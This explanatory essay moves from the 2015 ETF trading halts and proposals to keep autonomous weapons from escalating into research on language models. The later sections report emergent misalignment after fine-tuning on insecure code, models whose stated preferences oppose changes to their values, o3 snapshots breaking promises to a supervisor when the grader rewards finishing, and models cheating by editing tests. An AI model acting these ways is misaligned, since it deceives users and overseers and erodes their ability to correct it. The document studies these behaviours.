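American markets opened sharply lower on August 24, 2015, after fears about China's economy had pushed down share prices around the world. The price bands set off 1,278 trading halts that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. An SEC commissioner cited an estimate that more than 1,000 of them, about 85 percent, were in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), according to Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

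An ETF is a fund that holds shares or other assets and itself trades like a share. Arbitrage normally keeps the fund's price close to the value of its holdings. When the New York Stock Exchange opened that morning, safeguards against a sell-off kept nearly half of the securities held by ETFs from trading, so traders could not tell what the funds were worth.

Suppose a fund holds shares worth $100 at the previous day's prices, and half of them by value have not opened for trading. If the other half has not moved, a trader who thinks the unopened shares could open 0 to 20 percent lower knows only that the fund is worth between $90 and $100. The trader cannot reduce the risk by selling the unopened shares, so a cautious bid would be $90 or less. If the fund has many sellers and only cautious buyers, its price falls quickly.

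The falling ETF prices then triggered trading halts in the funds. According to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*, the SEC's study found that opening procedures and trading regulations had made the volatility worse. But the delays in New York cannot be the whole explanation. InvestmentNews notes that a large fund tracking the Nasdaq 100, listed on a different exchange, also swung wildly.

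The bands did block trades at prices far from the recent average, and some funds might have fallen even further without them. But the safeguard for shares disturbed the market in funds, which set off the safeguard for funds. This interaction between two protective rules supports Perrow's warning that safety devices create new ways to fail. NYSE's own paper, *Strengthening U.S. equity*, treated the day as a reason to improve how markets operate when prices break down, but still counted the bands among the useful reforms of recent years.

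### What a halt depends on

A market halt requires a single trading venue, or at least several exchanges that follow the same rule. When the New York Stock Exchange alone paused automatic trading in Accenture in 2010, orders went elsewhere. Someone must also have the authority to enforce the halt, as the Chicago exchange did with its five-second pause. Prices must be public so that nobody can dispute whether they have crossed the threshold for a halt. If the halt comes too late, the exchanges can cancel the worst trades.

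A trading halt is also fairly neutral between traders. Some would like to sell sooner, but nobody loses shares to a competitor while the market is closed. A pause in a battle, however, can help the side that needs to reload, repair its network or bring up reinforcements, which gives the other side a reason to refuse.

War has no common venue or referee, and the two sides may disagree about who attacked first and how much damage the attack did, so even an agreed threshold would be hard to apply.

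### Where the military proposals would cut the loop

In their 2021 paper for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre discuss a number of *confidence-building measures*, steps that governments take to build trust and prevent a war that neither side wants. They offer them as ideas to examine and do not recommend any in particular. Together with human approval and preset limits, the main proposals would affect a retaliation loop as follows:

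| Proposal | Effect on the loop | Could one side adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Delays each reply and gives a person the chance to cancel it | Yes |
| Preset limits | Cap the size, reach or duration of the replies | Yes |
| Keep-out zones | Prevent the machines from meeting | Only in part |
| Marking | Makes it less likely that a rival misreads a vehicle | Yes, but the rival must believe it |
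| Hotline | Helps leaders to stop later rounds | No |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Reduces provocations and limits the response to them | Only in part |

### Human approval and preset limits

Supporters of human approval sometimes call the person who gives it a "human circuit breaker". Even if that person approves every attack, the delay greatly slows escalation. If each side answers with 1.1 times the force it received, and a full exchange of one reply from each side takes 10 seconds, the latest reply after ten minutes is about 93,000 times as strong as the first attack. If both sides take an extra two minutes to approve each reply, only two full exchanges fit into those ten minutes, and the latest reply is about one and a half times as strong as the first attack. If only one side waits, four exchanges fit, and the force roughly doubles.

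The last figure assumes that the faster side only responds to attacks. If it keeps attacking during the two minutes, the slower side could lose while waiting for permission. Governments can partly solve this problem by keeping purely defensive fire automatic and requiring approval only for attacks on the other side.

Human approval is a safeguard only when the person has time and a reason to doubt the machine. Petrov had both in 1983, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not.

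Jamming can cut a weapon off from its human operator. A weapon that holds its fire whenever it loses contact is safe, but the enemy can disarm it with a jammer. If it keeps attacking instead, jamming won't disarm it, but it will be attacking without human control. One compromise is to let the weapon defend itself and return home.

Preset limits keep working without a radio link because the weapon carries them. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended limiting the duration, geographical area and scale of autonomous weapons' use. A limit on force directly reduces the damage weapons can do. If fifty faulty drones carry eight missiles each, but each drone may attack only twice before needing new approval, they can make 100 wrong attacks instead of 400. A limit on area keeps distant forces out of a local clash.

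A time limit on autonomous weapons helps to end a war. Horowitz and Scharre warn that leaders might agree to a cease-fire but be unable to recall weapons that are out of contact. Slow communications caused the same problem in the War of 1812, when armies fought the Battle of New Orleans after negotiators had signed a peace treaty. A weapon that stops attacking after six hours could break a cease-fire for six hours at most.

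An enemy can exploit a weapon's limits, however. An enemy who knows that a drone stops after six hours can hide until then, and one who knows its boundary can fire from just outside it. Keeping the limits secret partly solves this, since they restrain the weapon whether or not the enemy knows about them. But secret limits don't reassure the enemy, who may prepare for a much larger attack than the weapon can make.

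### Keep-out zones, markings and hotlines

Governments could declare some places off-limits to autonomous military vehicles, such as a demilitarized zone or the airspace along a commercial flight path. Vehicles kept apart cannot react to each other, and air traffic control relies on similar separation for safety. But clashes are most likely in places whose ownership governments dispute, where withdrawing vehicles can look like giving up a claim. Horowitz and Scharre therefore think zones are most promising where both sides already accept that an area is in dispute and have some arrangement for keeping their forces apart. Zones would do little in cyberspace, where distance offers no protection.

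Marking vehicles to show how autonomous they are is meant to prevent misunderstandings. A warning shot may deter a human crew but not a machine, so a captain would want to know which kind of vessel is approaching. The markings could be paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts. Militaries already send comparable signals, as when a fighter pilot tips a wing to reveal the missiles beneath it. But an opponent can't confirm autonomy by looking, as it can with missiles, so an army could use false markings. A radio broadcast would also reveal the vehicle's position.

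Accurate labels can also mislead. Many vehicles switch between levels of autonomy, and operators have caused accidents by misunderstanding their own machines. Outside observers would be even more likely to misunderstand them. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand can be at least as dangerous as no signal. Marking makes most sense on peacetime patrols, when both sides want to avoid an incident and have little to gain from deception.

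Hotlines connect the people who could stop the fighting. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set one up in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and India and Pakistan also have one. A phone call is far too slow to stop an exchange that goes through thirty rounds in five minutes. A call could still matter afterward, when leaders decide whether to send more distant forces.

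A hotline also addresses the fear of stopping first, because two leaders who both want to stop can agree on a time to do so together and then check whether the attacks have ceased. A caller might lie, and low trust will make the conversation harder, but leaders can make their words more believable through visible actions, such as recalling other drones. In a cyber conflict, the hotline would have to be independent of the networks under attack.

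### An Incidents at Sea Agreement for machines

The most developed proposal is for an *autonomous incidents agreement*, a set of rules for how autonomous vehicles should behave when they meet. It is modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which American and Soviet negotiators had worked on since 1967. Both countries kept their fleets and continued to compete, but the agreement regulated dangerous maneuvers and harassment between their navies, established ways to communicate about ships and submarines, and required regular consultations.

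The agreement's main attraction for autonomous vehicles is that it would regulate outward behavior, which avoids part of the secrecy problem. An inspector cannot see a drone's code, and no army would hand it over, but a rival can observe whether the drone keeps its distance or fires first. Horowitz and Scharre think the best rules would be self-enforcing, because a side that broke them would harm itself. The rule that armies must accept surrender is one example, since enemies who cannot surrender will fight to the end.

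A government could also announce a rule on its own, such as that its uncrewed ship will fire only if someone fires at it. If every country adopted this "shoot-second" rule, no exchange between their machines would begin unless one of them wrongly judged that it was under fire, which will sometimes happen. A drone that mistook a glint of sunlight for a rocket, as in Altmann and Sauer's scenario, would shoot first. Waiting for an impact would avoid that error but would sometimes mean losing the vehicle. A commander can more easily accept that loss when there is no crew aboard.

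The main difficulty is the temptation to break the rules. For centuries, European states had rules on how warships could stop and seize merchant vessels. Submarines in the First World War could not follow them without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. Rules for drones could fail in the same way if following them made the drones easy to destroy.

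Later agreements have a mixed record. In 1998 and 2014, the United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, but incidents have continued. India and China had several agreements about their disputed border and still fought there in 2020. Horowitz and Scharre think those agreements probably reduced the number of deaths, because both sides generally avoided using firearms. Everybody would have noticed a violation of that rule, so the fact that it held is encouraging for an incidents agreement.

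In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, argued for confidence-building measures with the United States that would include military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. Cyberspace is less promising because governments have not agreed on basic definitions there, some want to avoid limits on their behavior, and attacks are often hard to trace. An incidents agreement would therefore be most useful for ships and aircraft and least useful for cyber defenses, where a flash war is most plausible.

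### When friendly drones disagree

Machines in the same army can also interfere with each other. CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025), a study of autonomous systems in the American military, opens with a fictional example set in 2035. A surveillance drone detects what looks like an enemy tank among trees, and a commander sends two armed drones from different manufacturers. One identifies the target as an enemy tank, while the other identifies it with equal confidence as a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming prevents the drones from contacting a person, their batteries are running low and the target is about to move.

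A drone operating alone would not face this problem. But the example involves no feedback loop, and the disagreement is useful because it shows that at least one drone is wrong. Two drones with the same software might have made the same mistake and destroyed the friendly vehicle without pausing.

The army still has to decide in advance what the drones should do. Suppose it lets them attack only if both see an enemy. If each drone mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy 5 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, both will do so only 0.25 percent of the time. But the drones will also miss more targets. If each mistakes an enemy for a friend 10 percent of the time, at least one will do so 19 percent of the time, and the enemy will escape. The right rule depends on how much worse it is to kill friendly soldiers than to miss a tank, which is for commanders to decide, not the manufacturers.

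CNAS recommends *behavioral standards*, which would coordinate autonomous machines the way shared training and procedures coordinate human crews. Existing technical standards mostly cover how machines exchange data, while behavioral standards would also cover how they keep out of each other's way and avoid firing into each other's path. The study also recommends that developers use shared simulation tools to find conflicts before their drones meet in the field, and that testing authorities check whether systems work together.

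These are good remedies within one army, because the Pentagon can order both manufacturers to follow the same standard and test their drones together. An enemy has no reason to submit its software to such a test, which would expose it to manipulation, and any model of the software it did supply might be false. The same problem limits any attempt to simulate a flash war in advance.

Rivals can still share a few standards for outward behavior through an incidents agreement. An army can also test its own system against many invented opponents. If an opponent answers every attack with 1.5 times the force used against it, the exchange shrinks only if the army's system answers with less than about 0.67 times the force it receives. Testers can measure how strongly their system responds and whether fake signals strengthen that response, but they cannot know whether the real rival would respond with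 1.5 times the force.

### The rules in late 2026

American policy does not require a person to approve every attack. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase which has never been clearly defined. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would make the policy more specific, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. It would also require the Pentagon to record failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

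The draft would have the Pentagon's testing office check that weapons perform as expected against opponents who adapt. Interaction effects make this kind of testing necessary, but the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. The draft also urges the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

President Trump also ordered the military and national security agencies in June to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). An internal memo, reported on December 2, has since set deadlines for organizing it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).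 A single command could make it easier to impose common standards on American drones, but it would also have an institutional interest in using more of them.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. The declaration, which is not legally binding, calls for careful testing and for the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. Being able to deactivate a weapon helps in a retaliation loop only if operators can reach the weapon in time and are willing to stop before the enemy does.

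The 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons includes a major rival of the United States, but it has no means of verification and does not cover conventional weapons, cyberattacks or the warning systems that inform a president's decision. The Senate committee's draft would put a similar rule into American law. It would forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it would not ban AI from nuclear targeting.

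Horowitz and Scharre see little danger that governments would cheat on a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, since those that signed would mostly be ones that already intended to do so. For the same reason, the promise would change only so much. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might want automatic retaliation, and the Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for that reason. Without such a system, a frightened government could be quicker to launch on a false alarm. A government with secure nuclear forces gives up almost nothing by making the promise, and it prevents a computer error from leading directly to a launch.

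Treaty talks have moved slowly. Before the UN review conference on conventional weapons in November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favor of binding rules on autonomous weapons and about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026). But the conference decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. On November 21, after five days of talks, the members agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration of an international instrument" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

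The choice of "elaborate" over "negotiate" was deliberate. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), most members first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but they gave up one element after another to win over Russia and the United States. The text still mentioned negotiations, prohibitions and restrictions at 2 a.m., but all three were gone by 3:30, after Russian objections. Løvold favors a treaty and thinks its supporters should now pursue one elsewhere. A treaty without the main military powers could come sooner, but it would not bind the countries most likely to fight each other with advanced autonomous weapons.

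The conference's president, Julien Thoni, said the next stage should establish which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation. Two weapons could each comply with that law and still escalate against each other. A proposal by Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, addresses this risk more directly. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. If governments applied that standard to encounters between rival machines, they would have to predict how their own weapon would behave against one whose software they had never seen.

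## Emergence inside a single trained model

It is hard to predict how a weapon will behave against an unknown rival even when its own rules are simple. A trained model is even harder to predict because nobody wrote its rules.

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine its output. In the first stage of training, the model reads a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. An algorithm then compares these probabilities with the real next token, works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the real token more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the real token. If that probability rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the error falls from about 1.61 to 1.39. Training repeats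 this step an enormous number of times.

Developers then shape the result. In *fine-tuning*, they continue training on a smaller set of examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to a high score.

No one writes a rule for adding numbers or being polite at any stage of training. Anyone with access to the booksellers' pricing programs could have read their rules. But a language model's abilities and habits are spread across its parameters, and developers mostly discover them by giving the model tasks and looking at the answers.

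### Abilities that appear in larger models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) relies mainly on graphs of test scores against training computation to show that larger models have emergent abilities, which smaller ones lack. On some tests, the scores stay at the level of guessing while the computation grows many times over, and then they climb.

OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until it had 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. On a test of word meanings in context, even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later scored above chance without such a redesign when it was scaled up to 540 billion parameters.

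Some techniques also work only in large models. For example, prompting models to write out their intermediate steps improved their answers to math problems only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more.

These thresholds can change. One team found that fine-tuning on written instructions hurt performance on new tasks in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but another team soon got good results from smaller models of a different type. Wei and colleagues also expect better training data to lower some thresholds. Their main claim is that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models.

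### How the scoring can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer has *L* parts, that a model gets each part right with probability *p*, and that the answer counts only if every part is right. If the errors are independent, then:

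score = pᴸ

For an answer with ten parts, steady improvement in each part produces a very uneven improvement in the score:

| Accuracy per part | Average number of parts right | Answers with all ten parts right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6 percent |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11 percent |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60 percent |

The second improvement is smaller than the first if each part earns credit, but it raises the all-or-nothing score by 49 percentage points, compared with 10 for the first. A short test exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, the weakest of these models will more likely than not get no complete answer right and so appear to lack the ability altogether, although it would get about 60 right on 10,000 questions.

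Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in another way. If a question has two options and the probability a model assigns to the right one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the model's score on that question goes from zero to full marks.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs improved steadily with model size. When they used more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that over 92 percent of the abilities Wei had listed as emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, multiple choice and exact match. Finally, they took a family of small image-processing networks that improved smoothly at reproducing pictures, and made the ability seem to appear suddenly by counting only pictures with an error below a chosen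 cutoff.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already measured the underlying error on six of their tasks and found that it improved even while the scores stayed near chance. They considered scoring an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also occur on tests where partial credit makes no sense. The multiple-choice argument answers this objection fairly well. Wei and colleagues' other objection is harder to answer, because a developer cannot tell from a smooth error curve alone how large a model must be before its score rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that real emergent abilities are impossible, and Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought their reply did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

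All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right choice. A program trying to break into a computer network may have to complete ten steps in a row, and the network's owner cares mainly about whether it gets in. A laboratory that recorded only complete break-ins would see success jump from 11 to 60 percent between two models and might be surprised. If it had also measured the separate steps, it would have had some warning.

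The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) followed the suggestion to look inside models with continuous measures and still found abrupt changes, though the result may not hold for the largest models. It is well established that a scoring rule can make gradual progress look like a jump and that a finer measure gives better warning, but not that every jump arises this way.

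Even a good forecasting method works only for tasks that someone has thought to test. Wei and colleagues point out that developers do not explicitly include emergent tasks in the first stage of training and probably do not know all the tasks a model can perform.

Whether sudden or gradual, these abilities belong to one model. A laboratory needs no other AI system to find out whether its model can add numbers or break into computers. If the laboratory dislikes the result, it can change the training data or fine-tune the model to refuse, and then test again.

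### What insecure code taught GPT-4o

An ability is what a model can do, and a disposition is what it tends to do when several responses are open to it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can change a model's dispositions broadly, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for help with Python code, with answers containing security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice on subjects unrelated to code.

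The best-known figure for this experiment is that about 20 percent of answers were misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that this figure comes from eight questions the experiment's researchers picked afterward because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had registered in advance, the rate was 6 percent. The lower figure better indicates how widely the effect spreads, and it is still remarkable for a model whose extra training was all programming.

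Two comparison datasets help identify the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned on the standard questions, so the insecure code alone cannot explain the effect. Betley's team suggested that the model had learned something about the intentions behind the code, since only the original dataset showed an assistant harming an unsuspecting user.

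Researchers at OpenAI soon showed that code was not essential. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on the incorrect car maintenance advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Advice with subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

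Wang and colleagues got a similar result from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini became misaligned when a grader rewarded it for wrong answers, although it received only scores, not bad answers to copy. They take this as a sign that something like general bad behavior was already present in the model and easy for training to reach.

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and found a consistent effect in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. One of these, DeepSeek-V3.1, changed drastically. Asked to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, the version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

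*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four model families tested, including the newer GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5. Those models are also large, so the two studies agree. But size matters less with other training data. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which models with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time.

### Villains or similar questions?

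The OpenAI team explains the effect by what it calls *personas*. A model trained on vast amounts of text learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on insecure code reinforces anything that makes such code more probable. Strengthening a malicious persona is one easy way to do this, and it also makes that persona's other behavior more likely.

To test this, Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns, or features, many of which correspond to a recognizable subject or style. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They named the strongest the "toxic persona" because it responded to text by morally dubious characters. Adding this pattern to the activity of the normal GPT-4o made its answers malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned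 versions suppressed their bad behavior.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time.

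Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject talk of evil personas. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely a model's internal activity for each test question resembled its activity for the training data. The closer the resemblance, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship because it comes from whichever layer of each model gave the strongest result, but the pattern also held in many other layers.

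Two of their other experiments are also hard for the persona account to explain. When they changed only the format of the training data, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. When they simply told a model to play an evil character, its harmful answers showed no relationship with distance. If fine-tuning had turned the whole model into a villain, the fine-tuned model's answers should have shown the same pattern.

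Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how it would later respond to particular questions.

The two explanations are easier to combine than their supporters suggest. The experiments with added and subtracted features are hard to explain unless models contain something like a villainous persona, but that persona need not produce every answer. Resemblance to the training data may determine when the persona appears, and the persona may determine what the model then says.

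### Repairs that hide the problem

Early results suggested that emergent misalignment was easy to repair. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well. Schreiber and Goldstein found that many models learn the coding task before they become misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have prevented the misalignment while keeping at least 90 percent of the skill.

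*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such results. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to correct the misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the same model could repeatedly become misaligned and recover.

Dubiński and colleagues found a more serious problem, in which the repair worked only on the usual test questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

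The same thing happened with code. Models trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations looked safe on the standard questions, even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the mixture. But that GPT-4o model gave misaligned answers 25 percent of the time when instructed to write them as Python text. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code worked better, but about 0.4 percent of answers were still misaligned with the same instructions.

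A single misalignment rate can therefore mislead, much as a single score can for abilities. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that the rate depends on who judges the answers, the judge's threshold and the questions researchers ask, and that two models with similar rates can misbehave in different ways. The paper proposes measuring eight kinds of behavior separately and also testing for lost ability, so that researchers don't mistake a model that has merely become worse at answering for a malicious one.

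Schreiber and Goldstein mention that a defense ministry could fine-tune a model to refuse fewer requests and accidentally produce one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. This would be emergence within a model, because the ministry could discover the problem by questioning its own model and try to correct it by choosing other training examples or stopping training earlier. It would need to ask the right questions, including some that resemble the training data, but it would not need to know anything about an enemy's software.

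### Do models have values of their own?

Emergent misalignment begins when someone trains a model on bad examples. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked instead whether ordinary models already have values that nobody chose for them. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models many pairs of these outcomes and asked each model which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. To avoid mistaking a habit of choosing the first option for a preference, they presented each pair in both orders.

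If a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*, its preferences form a cycle and no ranking can describe them. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. For the largest models, the rate was below 1 percent.

The researchers next tried to describe each model's choices with a *utility function*, which assigns every outcome a number for how much the model values it. To allow for some inconsistency, they gave each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then:

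P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If *x* has an average value of 1, *y* has an average of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose *x* about 92 percent of the time. The formula predicted choices more accurately for more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

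Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The model never stated these exchange rates. The researchers fitted a curve to its choices about different numbers of lives, with *N* lives worth *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*, and calculated how many lives in one country had the same value as one life in another. If *a* is the same for both countries, a difference of 2.3*a* between their values of *b* gives a rate of ten to one, and a difference of 4.6*a* gives a hundred to one. Fairly ordinary differences in preference can therefore produce very large ratios, so the evidence supports the direction of the bias better than its size.

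The larger models also tended to have preferences against changes to their own values, although Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that current models resist such changes. More reassuringly, larger models generally had stronger preferences against gaining power by coercion.

Later studies support the finding that the choices are consistent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and correctly predicted about 94 percent of the choices not used to fit the rankings. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studied models' actual choices rather than their stated preferences, and again found more coherence in more capable models.

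It is less clear that these rankings guide what a model does. When researchers in the original study asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option only a little over 60 percent of the time. The full title of *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* refers to a "utility-behavior gap", and *AI Revealed Preferences* cites other work in which models often acted inconsistently with their reported values.

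Results also depend on how researchers question a model. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompts changed models' answers to a questionnaire about their values by about 9 percent but changed their decisions in concrete scenarios by only 2.5 percent, so decisions are probably the more reliable evidence.

A consistent ranking could also come from a model's training data rather than from a goal. People write constantly about which events are good and bad, and a model that learned their usual judgments well would rank outcomes consistently without trying to bring any of them about. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared training data is why the rankings of different models become more alike as the models grow. The distinction matters to a military user because a model that ranks lives unequally when asked might do no harm as a translator, but could be dangerous if it helped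 choose targets and the ranking affected its choices.

Here too, researchers can study one model by itself and try to change it. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on American census data. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations outside the training. The results show a change in the model's stated preferences, but changing its behavior could be a separate task if stated preferences and behavior are only loosely connected.

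### Learning to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, a developer hopes the model will learn to do the task well, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right behavior, an observer cannot tell which of these the model has learned.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research found a way to separate them. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers double quotation marks in computer code and users who prefer single ones. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The documents described only what the grader and the users wanted, so that a model could not imitate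 an AI that obeyed one or the other.

The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks and calculated:

gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader wants them) − (rate of double quotes when the users want them)

A model that follows the grader has a large positive gap, and one that follows the users has a negative gap. The documents had to give two parties conflicting preferences, because in earlier trials models that learned one party's preferences often attributed them to the others too.

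They applied this method to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 and tested each with three choices of coding style. As training progressed, the snapshots increasingly followed the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with an invented European law. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

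The most worrying result concerns honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could finish the job only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
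|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 percent | 24 percent | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87 percent | 9 percent | 78 points |

The late snapshot was more honest than the early one when the grader favored honesty. Training had therefore made the model's honesty depend much more on what it expected the grader to reward, rather than simply making the model less honest. The difference between the honesty rates under the two grader preferences is more informative than either rate alone, because documents about keeping promises seem to have made the early snapshot more honest whichever the grader favored.

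These results come from one training run, and the snapshots had received no safety training, so they do not show how the released version of o3 behaved. The tasks were mostly short programming exercises, and the invented documents may have changed the models in ways the researchers did not notice.

A check on another organization's models makes the method more credible. Redwood Research had used reinforcement learning to produce models that cheat on programming tests by editing the tests. For one, the average gap in favor of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another, it rose only from 2 to 15 points. The results match Redwood's independent impression that the first model had absorbed the cheating more thoroughly.

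Reward-seeking is also a reason to interpret simulated crises cautiously. In Payne's war games, the side that escalated further gained territory. A model that had learned to look for whatever earns a high score might therefore escalate regardless of what its opponent did.

Like the other dispositions, reward-seeking is a property of one model that its developer can test without a rival's system. But ordinary safety tests are a poor way to find it, because they have graders too, and a reward-seeking model will try to pass. Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by changing what the model had learned about the grader, instead of stating the grader's wishes in the test. They are unsure whether this will keep working on more capable models, which might recognize that someone has altered their beliefs.

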